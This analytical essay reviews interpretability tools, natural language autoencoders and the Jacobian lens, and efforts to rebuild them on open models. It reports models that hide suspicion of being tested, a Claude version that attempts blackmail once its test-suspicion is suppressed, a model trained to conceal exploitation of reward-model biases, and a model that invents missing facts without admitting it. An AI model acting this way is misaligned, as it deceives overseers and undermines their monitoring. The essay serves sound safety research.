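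Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, designed harder tests for Qwen3-8B that address the weakness of the first five. Their work isn't independent, because Bazzani did it during an Anthropic fellowship and Mossing is an Anthropic researcher who helped write the original NLA paper.

One test concerns things a model may have worked out but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked Qwen for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately when it read the NLA's explanations than when it read the text itself. The explanations evidently added information, but it is less clear that Qwen uses this information when it writes, because the verbalizer had learned from a stronger model's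 summaries how to put such clues into words.

Another test concerns the cause of a model's mistake. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 questions in which a square marked the correct answer, then one in which the square marked a wrong answer. If Qwen chose the wrong answer, they removed the square and asked again. If Qwen then answered correctly, the square had caused the mistake; if it repeated the mistake, something else had. This gives ground truth about the cause of the model's behaviour without anyone reading an activation.

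A grader then had to separate the two kinds of mistake, 438 of each, by reading the explanations. The grader's performance rose in the first 100 training steps but did not improve with longer training or with any of several changes to the tool. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

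For a third test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it invented the missing fact without admitting it. Some of the NLA's explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that Qwen registered the fact as made up. The grader also flagged about 1 percent of readings from transcripts without any invention, a false alarm rate that few other NLA tests measure. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

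### Hidden codes and invented details

Two models trained together could develop a private code. The verbalizer might write text that looks like plain English but conveys information to the reconstructor through word choice or word order. A human reader would then misunderstand the explanation even though the reconstruction was excellent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by rewriting explanations in ways that kept their meaning and measuring how much the FVE fell. They paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their bullet points. Each change caused only a small drop, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the explanations to a summary lowered the FVE much more, but a summary also leaves out legitimate information.

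Denamganaï, working outside Anthropic, found much the same. Paraphrasing the explanations with a model that had not trained with the NLA typically did 2.1 percent as much damage as substituting an explanation from another conversation. Shuffling the words did about 15 percent as much. About one paraphrase in twenty did far more damage than the typical one, for no reason a reader could see.

The tested NLAs seem to communicate mostly in ordinary language, though this could change with more training. In some early runs without a warm start, Anthropic's verbalizer produced garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

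A bigger problem in practice is confabulation, where an explanation contains fluent and often plausible claims that are false. For a passage on Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 tool named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were at least related to the subject.

The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. This is puzzling because deleting a true claim from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should favour true claims. Šekrst and Geld take the flat rate as evidence that reconstruction does not push explanations towards the truth.

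Outside work on open models has found less favourable results. In Zhang and Turner's normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent by the end of training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) also report that confabulation grows under the usual training, and that a different training signal curbs this growth on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

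Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer directly for true claims during the last 50 training steps, and its explanations became more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to write vague, hedged text, which contains fewer errors partly because it makes fewer definite claims.

Anthropic's researchers advise readers to look for themes and to give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims are more often true. But neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer explains them all, so similar explanations are not independent evidence.

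### Checks by other methods

In several case studies, Anthropic's researchers treated an NLA explanation as a hypothesis and tested it in some other way. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result.

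The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly parts of a model's internal processing contribute to its output. The graph showed that components for "ends in 91" responded while the model read the question, and that they influenced the final answer more than the components for the tool's result did. This is good evidence for the suggested mechanism, because an attribution graph doesn't depend on the verbalizer's choice of words.

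The most convincing check compared the tool's explanations with the language of the model's replies. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the explanations consistently mentioned the language the model was about to use and rarely mentioned any other.

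The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. An NLA that only summarised the text would probably not have led them to these examples. To prove that the examples caused the behaviour, the researchers would still have needed to train the model without them.

A third method is to edit the explanation. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation, a technique called steering. About half the time, the model wrote a rhyme that fitted the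 edit, ending in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were barely coherent.

Replacing the activation, instead of adding the difference, had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. This suggests that an NLA can read a plan at one layer even if the model mainly uses the plan at another.

Pushing the model towards "mouse" could make it more likely to write that word whether or not it had planned a rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment where the instructions rewarded even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without naming any number to write. The model then gave odd answers more often than it did after a random change to the activation. They conclude that the explanation captures what the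 model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may act like a new instruction, which would produce the same response. The experiment shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, but it doesn't settle whether that state is a belief.

The researchers selected all of these cases. The cases show that an NLA can lead to a correct and surprising hypothesis, but not how many of its hypotheses would fail the same checks.

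### Suspicion that the model never mentions

The claim that Claude suspects it is being tested can't be confirmed by finding outside evidence, as the claim about faulty training data could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious, and checked whether the readings rose and fell accordingly. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of Claude's response, and a grading model decided whether each explanation referred to a test. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one explanation did.

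The researchers first compared tests with real use. The readings exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced suspicion on seven of those ten. Anthropic reports 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations on its website.

As a further control, the researchers ran the tool on 50 transcripts of real programming sessions. It flagged two (4 percent), both of them conversations about designing evaluations. Because the sample is so small, the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 1 to 13 percent, so a reading just above 5 percent could be noise. The readings of 16 percent on the destructive coding test and 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified are above that interval.

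Next they steered the model using the average difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt without that statement. Adding this difference raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered them. In three other safety tests, subtracting more of it steadily lowered the readings.

This resembles the electrostatic pulses on Levine and Garwin's bar and is open to the objection Collins raised about them. The added signal comes from a prompt that explicitly mentions testing, and a suspicion that arises by itself may look different inside the model. The experiment also alters the activations that the NLA reads. It shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test, but not that a reading in an unaltered transcript means the model suspects a test.

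For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a bare multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the laboratory and wanted help identifying it. The readings were lower or unchanged in all 11 cases, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

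The three results agree, which would be surprising if the readings were just noise, but they still have more than one possible interpretation. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state representing artificial wording or exam formatting would also move in the predicted direction each time. For example, realistic rewriting removes both the formatting and whatever suspicion it caused.

The grading rule was meant to exclude explanations that merely describe a task's format, but it counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness of being tested. A model could recognise a well-known problem without concluding that it was being tested. Some of the 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect familiarity with the problems.

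*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) separates recognising a test question from recognising an intent to evaluate, and finds that results for the two can differ. A model trained to emit a visible marker produced it in 72.4 percent of cases where the original model's output had included a remark about a test question, compared with 16.5 percent of other cases. Where the original model's output had included a remark about an intent to evaluate, the rate was 10.6 percent, compared with 23.7 percent elsewhere.

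The same study shows why high agreement with human graders can be misleading. Its grading model matched the human label for intent in 46 of 50 cases, or 92 percent, but the humans rejected four of the 18 cases it flagged. Most of the agreement came from easy cases that neither the model nor the humans flagged. The 97 percent agreement on 186 explanations in Anthropic's study could likewise hide a higher error rate among the flagged explanations, depending on how many of the 186 were positive.

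### False alarms among fifty explanations

The rule that one flagged explanation is enough makes small error rates matter a great deal. Suppose the tool and grader wrongly flag an explanation with probability p, and that errors at different tokens are independent. The chance that all 50 explanations escape a false alarm is (1 − p)⁵⁰, so the chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

The table gives the result for three error rates, and for a stricter rule that requires two flagged explanations.

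| False alarms per explanation | Transcripts flagged if one is enough | Transcripts flagged if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 13.9% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 8.9% |

Under Anthropic's rule, an error rate of 1 percent would produce a reading of 39.5 percent for a model that never suspected anything. Bazzani and Mossing measured an error rate of about 1 percent in their test for invented facts, although they used a different NLA and grader.

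Hand-grading 186 explanations cannot rule this out. Even if the researchers had found no false alarms, the true rate could have been as high as 1.6 percent, enough to flag more than half of all transcripts. Hand-grading also misses false alarms that come from the verbalizer. If the verbalizer produces a false reference to a test, the grader and the humans will correctly agree that the reference is there.

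The real programming sessions are better evidence because they test the tool and grader together. Two flagged transcripts in 50 correspond to an error rate of about 0.08 percent per explanation, or about 0.3 percent at the top of the 95 percent interval. But these rates apply to ordinary programming, and a staged blackmail plot contains more material that might lead the verbalizer to produce a false reference to a test. Anthropic's researchers partly addressed this by including real traffic that had been flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around safeguards, and the readings there were also low.

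Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both flagged sessions were about evaluations, so one explanation mentioning a test made others more likely to mention one. When errors cluster like this, the same average error rate produces fewer flagged transcripts than the table shows. If all 50 explanations in a transcript were right or wrong together, an error rate of 1 percent would result in only 1 percent of transcripts being flagged.

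Conversely, if flags are independent, a reading of 16 percent requires only about one flagged explanation in 290. Publishing the number of flagged explanations in each transcript would let readers apply the two-flag rule themselves. That rule fits the researchers' advice to trust recurring claims, but it would miss suspicions that appear at only one of the sampled tokens.

### From claims about the text to claims about beliefs

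Anyone with the transcript can check whether an explanation describes the text correctly, but the tool's value for safety depends on claims that nobody can check this way, such as that the model feels manipulated. NLAs are usually right only about the text's themes, which weakens any argument from their accuracy about the text to their accuracy about the model's beliefs.

The second half is also doubtful, because errors about beliefs may have different causes. During the warm start, the verbalizer learned from Claude's guesses about what a model "must be thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the prompt used to get these guesses is leading and introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer is also a complete language model that can make its own inferences. If an activation represents a contrived story about an engineer's affair, the verbalizer might infer that the story is a test,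 even if the model under study had not.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbalizer sees one activation instead of the whole conversation. The argument is reasonable, but they present it as speculation. One could test it by giving the tool activations from contrived stories where there is independent reason to think the model took them at face value.

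The test with the misleading square comes closest to such a check, because it independently establishes a fact about the model's processing. NLAs' performance on this test stopped improving early, which gives some reason to expect them to be less dependable about why a model acts than about what it is reading. But the evidence comes from a small model, and suspicion of a test may be easier to detect than the influence of a hint.

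Anthropic's researchers recommend confirming any NLA hypothesis by another method. Šekrst and Geld object that this advice works where it is least needed. Other methods can check a hypothesis about a rhyme or a language switch, but there may be no other way to find out whether a production model has a hidden goal or an unstated suspicion. This is close to the experimenter's regress, since the only sure sign that a tool reads beliefs correctly would be that it reports the correct belief.

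The readings are still useful despite this objection. The manipulations give good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 represents some difference between tests and real use, often without mentioning it. A developer can use the readings to compare which of two tests looks more artificial. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that Claude believed it was in a test in 16 percent of the destructive coding transcripts.

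### A deliberately planted fault

Researchers can create a test case with a known hidden motive by training a model to have one. Anthropic did this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason.

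An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA or other tools. It won if it discovered that the model knew about the biases and was exploiting them. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one won less than 3 percent. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found an explanation that mentioned known reward model biases.

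This is stronger evidence than the five tasks, because the conversation alone rarely gave the answer away. But several features of the set-up favoured the NLA:

- The verbalizer started as a copy of the faulty model, so it had absorbed the invented documents too. This would also be the normal procedure in a real audit.
- The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant information. NLAs from a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward model bias.
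- They extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because the earlier rules had undervalued it. They tuned the new rules on 22 hand-graded reports before applying them to every run.

The NLA didn't help in every condition. When agents could search only the collection that contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone. The tool also didn't help them find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause.

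A detection rate of 12 to 15 percent also means that a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no fault. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a fault like this one at 50 percent, and assumes the tool never reports a fault in a model that has none. If a run with a 15 percent detection rate finds nothing, that chance falls only to 46 percent. Ten independent runs would find an existing fault at least once about 80 percent of the time, but the auditor would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. To measure false positives, researchers would need to run the same audit on models without a planted fault.

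Researchers can run more trials when the fault is simpler. Bazzani and Mossing used 20 published versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word, with 100 prompts for each. A grader read one explanation at a time and made three guesses at the word. For six of these models, the standard NLA revealed the word more reliably when it received an activation from an earlier layer than the one it was trained on. An NLA that read many layers at once did better on these six. In an audit of an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a secret or which layer holds it.

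## Rebuilding an instrument on an open model

In July 2026, two months after it announced NLAs, Anthropic published a second tool for reading activations, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. Outsiders cannot apply it to Claude either, but they can build a J-lens for an open model. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had already done this before Anthropic's paper appeared. His account appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert responses that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

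### From an activation to a list of words

The J-lens improves on an older technique called the logit lens. After the last layer, a language model rescales each token's activation (a step called normalization) and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies these final steps to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well late in the model, but the result is mostly gibberish for earlier layers because they arrange their information differently.

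The J-lens first translates the early activation into the form that the last layers use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build and apply it in four steps:

1. They run the model on a piece of ordinary text. For each number in an activation at a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change would alter each number in the final activations, both at the same token and at every later one. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian. If raising one number by 0.01 would raise a final number by 0.003, the entry for that pair is 0.3.
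2. They average these tables over token positions and over many texts. Anthropic used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This leaves one square table for each layer.
3. To read an activation, they multiply it by the table for its layer, then apply the model's own normalization and unembedding.
4. They sort the vocabulary by score and read the words at the top.

In symbols, the table for layer ℓ is:

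J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same or a later token, and E is the average. The reading of an activation h is then:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, gives the logit lens.

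The averaging matters because a concept's effect can vary from text to text. In a sentence about how many legs a spider has, the idea of a spider makes the word "eight" more likely. Across thousands of unrelated sentences, its most consistent effect should be to make the word "spider" more likely. The lens is meant to pick up this general tendency, so it can show a concept the model is using even when the model isn't about to output the word for it.

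The lens outputs a list of single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a concept that has no one-token name may be missed. The list also doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and those from the last few layers just show the next word. Even in the layers between, Gurnee and colleagues found some lists they could not interpret, and they have not measured how common these are.

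The same calculation gives each token a direction in activation space, which researchers can use to edit the model's activations. They can measure how strongly an activation points towards "spider" and towards "ant", swap the two amounts, and continue running the model.

### What Anthropic reports for Claude

Gurnee and colleagues started with cases where they knew what the lens should find. They wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The sets covered multi-step recall, associations, several languages, arithmetic, poetry and typos. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens found the unstated step more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though only by a modest margin for recall and associations. It also beat the tuned lens, a method trained to predict the model's eventual output. On a question whose answer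 was "red" and whose unstated step was "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from early on and ranked "Mars" lower.

The edits test whether the model uses what the lens finds. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. After the researchers swap "spider" for "ant" inside the model, it answers 6. But such edits often fail. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, repeats the paper's result that swapping one concept for another produced the appropriate answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the edit's strength.

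Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes more broadly that the concepts the lens finds form a small workspace, which Claude can report on, control on request and use for reasoning, and that routine work such as grammar goes on without it. For example, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

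The most important claim for safety testing is about the staged blackmail scenario. Before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. They conclude that the model had refrained from blackmail partly because it suspected a test.

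Nanda doubts this inference because he considers the experiment confounded. Removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write words such as "fictional", and not writing that it is in a test may itself change how the model behaves. He still expects a real effect in the direction Anthropic reports.

### The rebuild on Qwen

Anthropic chose the commentators and gave Nanda an advance draft. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, discussed the paper with one of its authors over several rounds in May and June, and the researchers added analyses to it after reading the first draft of their commentary. Nanda also mentions follow-up experiments that addressed an alternative explanation. The process therefore resembled peer review with reviewers chosen by Anthropic. Nanda's account deserves more weight than an ordinary endorsement because he works for a competitor, did his own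 experiments and reports the failures.

He worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, whom he supervised in MATS, a research training programme. They built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, from 25 texts of 128 tokens each. They left out the first four tokens of each text because the activations there were unusually large. They wrote new data suited to Qwen's abilities for the six sets of prompts, and they concede they did not refine it much.

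| Test | Result on Qwen | Nanda's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing which item the model says it thought of | Weak positive effect | |
| Holding a thought on instruction while copying text | Moderate success | |
| Several languages | Replicated, for both reading and editing | |
| Typos | Replicated | |
| Associations | Low scores, counted as a success | The data allowed only one correct answer per item |
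| Multi-step recall | Ambiguous | The questions were probably too easy |
| Poetry | Failed | Possibly his team's error or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic | Failed | Possibly his team's error or a weaker model |

The recall test gave an ambiguous result on Qwen. One question asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. If the model first identifies France and then retrieves its capital, replacing France with another country inside the model should change the answer. It did, but replacing Paris directly worked better throughout. This suggests that the directions for a country and its capital may be so similar that editing one partly edits the other. On Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, editing the intermediate step worked much better than editing the answer, which is hard to explain by similarity alone.

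Nanda concludes that he has replicated the core claims. This seems fair for the claim that the lens can find unspoken concepts in a model other than Claude. Whether he replicated the others is less clear, because he explained each disappointing result after seeing it. He counted the association test as a success because relevant words ranked well above unrelated ones when he looked at examples. The explanation may well be right, but the test would be more convincing if the team had decided in advance what would count as a failure.

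The failures on poetry and arithmetic bring back the experimenter's regress, since they could mean that the lens does not find these concepts or that the team built or tested it badly. Qwen may also be too weak to form the concepts at all. For example, it may not plan the rhymes that the lens is meant to find.

The same lens succeeded on the language and typo prompts, so a gross mistake in building it is unlikely, but the poetry or arithmetic data could still contain a mistake. Anthropic has since released its code and original prompts, which would help to find one. To test whether Qwen's weaker general ability explains the failure on arithmetic, the team could keep only the sums that Qwen answers correctly without writing out any steps. If the lens still missed the intermediate values, weaker ability would be a poor explanation, although Qwen might reach the answer by a different method.

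Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as "what does it mean". The team also found that four of these tokens ranked high on ambiguous text such as crossword clues, lines of verse and puns, a result that is not in Anthropic's paper. When the team pushed the model away from these tokens, it recognized fewer puns. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the unedited model explained the joke, while the edited one praised the egg's nutritional value.

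Nanda sees the speed of this discovery as a sign that the method is sound. He also rightly calls the finding preliminary. The team chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent and tested only two prompts in each of three categories. Pushing at a single position did nothing, and removing the tokens' directions instead of pushing against them had little effect.

### What a rebuild costs

Building a J-lens takes little compute because it doesn't require training a new model. The main computation is the backward pass, which traces an output back to the activations that influenced it. Each text needs as many backward passes as there are numbers in an activation. Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, has activations of 3,584 numbers, so ten texts require about 36,000 passes, and the thousand texts Anthropic used would require about 3.6 million.

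The J-lens can work with far fewer than those thousand texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that on Sonnet 4.5, ten were enough for it to beat both older methods, and more brought only modest improvements. Nanda's team also tried Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. With four texts, the calculation took about an hour on eight H200 chips. The lens seemed to do reasonably well on the tests, though the team did not check it thoroughly.

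That is about 8 chip-hours, compared with 576 for the main training stage of Anthropic's NLA for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B. The comparison is rough, because the chips differ and the larger Qwen model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. Still, many university groups could build a J-lens, while most could not build an NLA for a large model. For still larger models, Nanda expects the main difficulty to be running a backward pass at all, since the model may not fit on one machine.

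The written description was also enough to rebuild the tool, without the laboratory visits that the sapphire measurement required. Nanda reports that a coding agent built it fairly well from the J-lens paper. He used the appendices for details and for tests to confirm that the tool worked, and he advises others to read some of the results themselves, especially if an agent wrote the code.

The formula in the main text traces effects through to the final layer, but according to an appendix, the lens that Anthropic used for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier because the last layer can add noise to the readings. Nanda's team also stopped one layer early. Someone who worked only from the main text would have built a slightly different instrument, though Gurnee and colleagues report that the choice makes little difference.

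### A rebuild from a second-hand account

*JLence*, a personal project on the code-sharing site GitHub, tests how well the method can be rebuilt from its description. The developer followed a blog post about the method, without using Anthropic's code, and worked on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory. The project covers four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Computing the full set of tables took about 90 seconds for the smallest model and 20 minutes for the largest. Nobody appears to have reviewed the work.

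The project's checks on its own arithmetic are worth copying in other rebuilds. With a table that changes nothing, the J-lens should give exactly the same scores as the logit lens, and it did. The author also nudged activations slightly and measured how the output changed. The results matched the calculated rates of change to within about 2 percent. The error on the largest model was 7 percent until the author found that the nudge was too small for the computer's rounding and made it larger. Such checks can show that the code follows the formula, but not whether the words it produces describe what the model is doing.

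By its author's count, *JLence* reproduces five of six findings. That count overstates the result, because one of the five is the arithmetic check and another, which the author calls anecdotal, compares models' descriptions of themselves with what the lens shows. The close numerical matches are with the blog post's results on small open models, not with Anthropic's results on Claude.

The best of the five concerns a question whose answer is Paris and whose unstated intermediate step is France. On Gemma-2-9b, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked Paris first at layer 25, with France close behind, while the logit lens did not find Paris until layer 31. *J-Space* reports a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, using a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, and the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The explainer sensibly warns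 that a list containing "spider" looks convincing partly because the reader already knows the answer.

The finding that failed to replicate is the one that supports the idea of a separate workspace. When *JLence* replaced Spanish with French in Gemma-2-9b, the model named the language as French, as Claude had, but unlike Claude it also continued the passage in French. In another test, removing the most important J-lens directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for random directions. Routine abilities fell by 17.4 percent without the J-lens directions and by 42.9 percent without the random ones. The edits evidently did damage, but not the selective damage that Gurnee and colleagues report.

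*JLence* attributes this to the size of the models. That is plausible, since Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Claude models were better at holding a thought when instructed to. But the project also used a simpler procedure than Anthropic's to choose which directions to remove, and that could be the cause instead.

Another of its results is also hard to explain by size alone. Exchanging France for China should not affect a question about the capital of Germany. The edit disturbed the German answer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but not in the 7-billion one. It disturbed the answer badly in the 9-billion one, which named Beijing with a probability of 0.72. This largest model comes from a different family, which may matter more than size.

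### What a substitute model can establish

The rebuilds show that the J-lens works on at least one model other than Claude and that outsiders can follow the published description. Both findings make it less likely that Anthropic's results come from a simple mistake or undisclosed tricks.

Outsiders can also use an open model to measure how often an instrument is wrong. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce many false positives and wants more data on how many. Outsiders can plant a known secret or motive in an open model, run the lens on copies with and without it, and count the errors. They have already used open models to measure the errors of NLAs. Anthropic has made similar work on the J-lens easier, with open-source code and an interactive version for open models on the website Neuronpedia.

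Released code saves work and removes doubts about what the authors did, but any bug in it will produce the same error for everyone who runs it. A rebuild from the written description can expose such a bug, though it may introduce new ones. It is useful to have both and compare their readings of the same activations in the same open model. If the readings disagree, one of the programs has a mistake that somebody can find.

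A rebuild on an open model does not confirm a particular reading from the closed model. If a university group ran the blackmail scenario on Qwen and saw "fake" and "fictional" at the same points, that would be evidence about Qwen. To conclude that Anthropic's reading of Sonnet 4.5 was right, the group would have to assume that the two models represent suspicion in the same way, that Anthropic ran its lens correctly that time, and that it did not leave out runs with less striking words. A rebuild offers some support for the first assumption and almost none for the others.

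A negative result would not refute the reading either. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the workspace changes with model size, or whether small models have one. Until this is known, someone defending any claim about Claude can dismiss a failure on a small model as irrelevant but accept a success as confirmation.

Tests on a series of open models would make this harder. If an effect grew steadily from 1 billion to 400 billion parameters and appeared in several model families, we could reasonably expect it in Claude. If it appeared in some models but not others, as the German control did, we would have little basis for predicting whether Claude has it. The run on the 397-billion-parameter model shows that outsiders can already run models at the upper end of such a series.

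### When two instruments agree

A reading of Claude would be better supported if a different instrument, applied to Claude itself, gave the same result. Gurnee and colleagues tried this with evaluation awareness, comparing the J-lens with the NLA on Claude Opus 4.6. For each activation, they calculated a J-lens score based on how much more probable "fictional" and "simulation" were than a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

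The researchers applied both tools at the start of the model's turns in a collection of automated audits, about 94,000 positions. The NLA and its grader flagged 198 of these, or 0.2 percent, as showing suspicion that the model had not voiced. They then compared the flagged positions with 594 others. In a random pair of one flagged and one unflagged position, the flagged one has the higher J-lens score about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

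The two tools clearly pick up something in common, but they may not usually flag the same positions. The NLA flagged a quarter of the positions in the comparison but only one in 475 in the full collection. If a cut-off on the J-lens score caught 80 percent of the positions that the NLA flagged and 25 percent of the rest, which is roughly what such a result allows, it would pick out more than 23,000 positions in the full collection. The NLA would have flagged fewer than one in a hundred of them.

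Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the NLA study's three manipulations. On all six evaluations, the J-lens score rose when they steered the model towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the score on all 11 sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. The comparison with real use was less consistent, with only 12 of 16 evaluations scoring higher than internal programming sessions and only 10 higher than conversations on Anthropic's website.

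Nanda thinks this agreement supports each method somewhat. He would have expected some of it anyway, because both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, where words are represented as lists of numbers. The J-lens ends by scoring an activation against the model's vocabulary, and the NLA's verbalizer receives the activation in place of a word. If an activation resembles the word "fictional" for some innocent reason, both tools may be misled. For example, Gurnee and colleagues note that the word could become active during an ordinary discussion of a novel.

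The J-lens experiments also used the other study's evaluations and rewritten prompts, and some of its transcripts. Repeating the manipulations with a second tool therefore cannot show whether the readings reflect suspicion or only artificial wording.

Some made-up numbers show how much shared error matters. Suppose that a model suspects a test in 5 percent of transcripts. An instrument detects 80 percent of these cases and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 transcripts, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, so a flagged transcript has only a 30 percent chance of being a real case:

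(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

If a second instrument has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two will agree on 32 correct flags and between nine and ten wrong ones, so the chance that a flag is correct rises to 77 percent for transcripts that both flag. If the second instrument makes exactly the same errors as the first, its agreement doesn't change that chance.

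| Evidence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that the suspicion is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two positives, independent errors | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Two positives, half of false alarms shared | 32 | 47.5 | 40% |
| Two positives, identical errors | 40 | 95 | 30% |

In the third row, the second instrument repeats half of the first one's false alarms, but its hits are still independent. Even this partial overlap removes most of the benefit. The J-lens and the NLA probably fall between the second row and the last. The published comparison can't show where, because it measures how often the tools agree and not how often they are wrong together.

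Researchers could use an open model to measure how often both tools raise a false alarm on the same case. They would run the tools on cases where they know the model has no reason to suspect a test, including conversations about novels, films and computer simulations. If each tool raised a false alarm in 10 percent of cases, both would do so together in about 1 percent with independent errors. A joint rate near 10 percent would mean that the second tool was almost redundant. The result would apply only to that model.

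Disagreements between tools can be more revealing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the J-lens to an automated investigator and had it judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. This investigator did about as well as one with an NLA on four transcripts and worse on two. But the answer key came from the NLA study, so the J-lens lost points whenever it contradicted the NLA, even if the J-lens was right.

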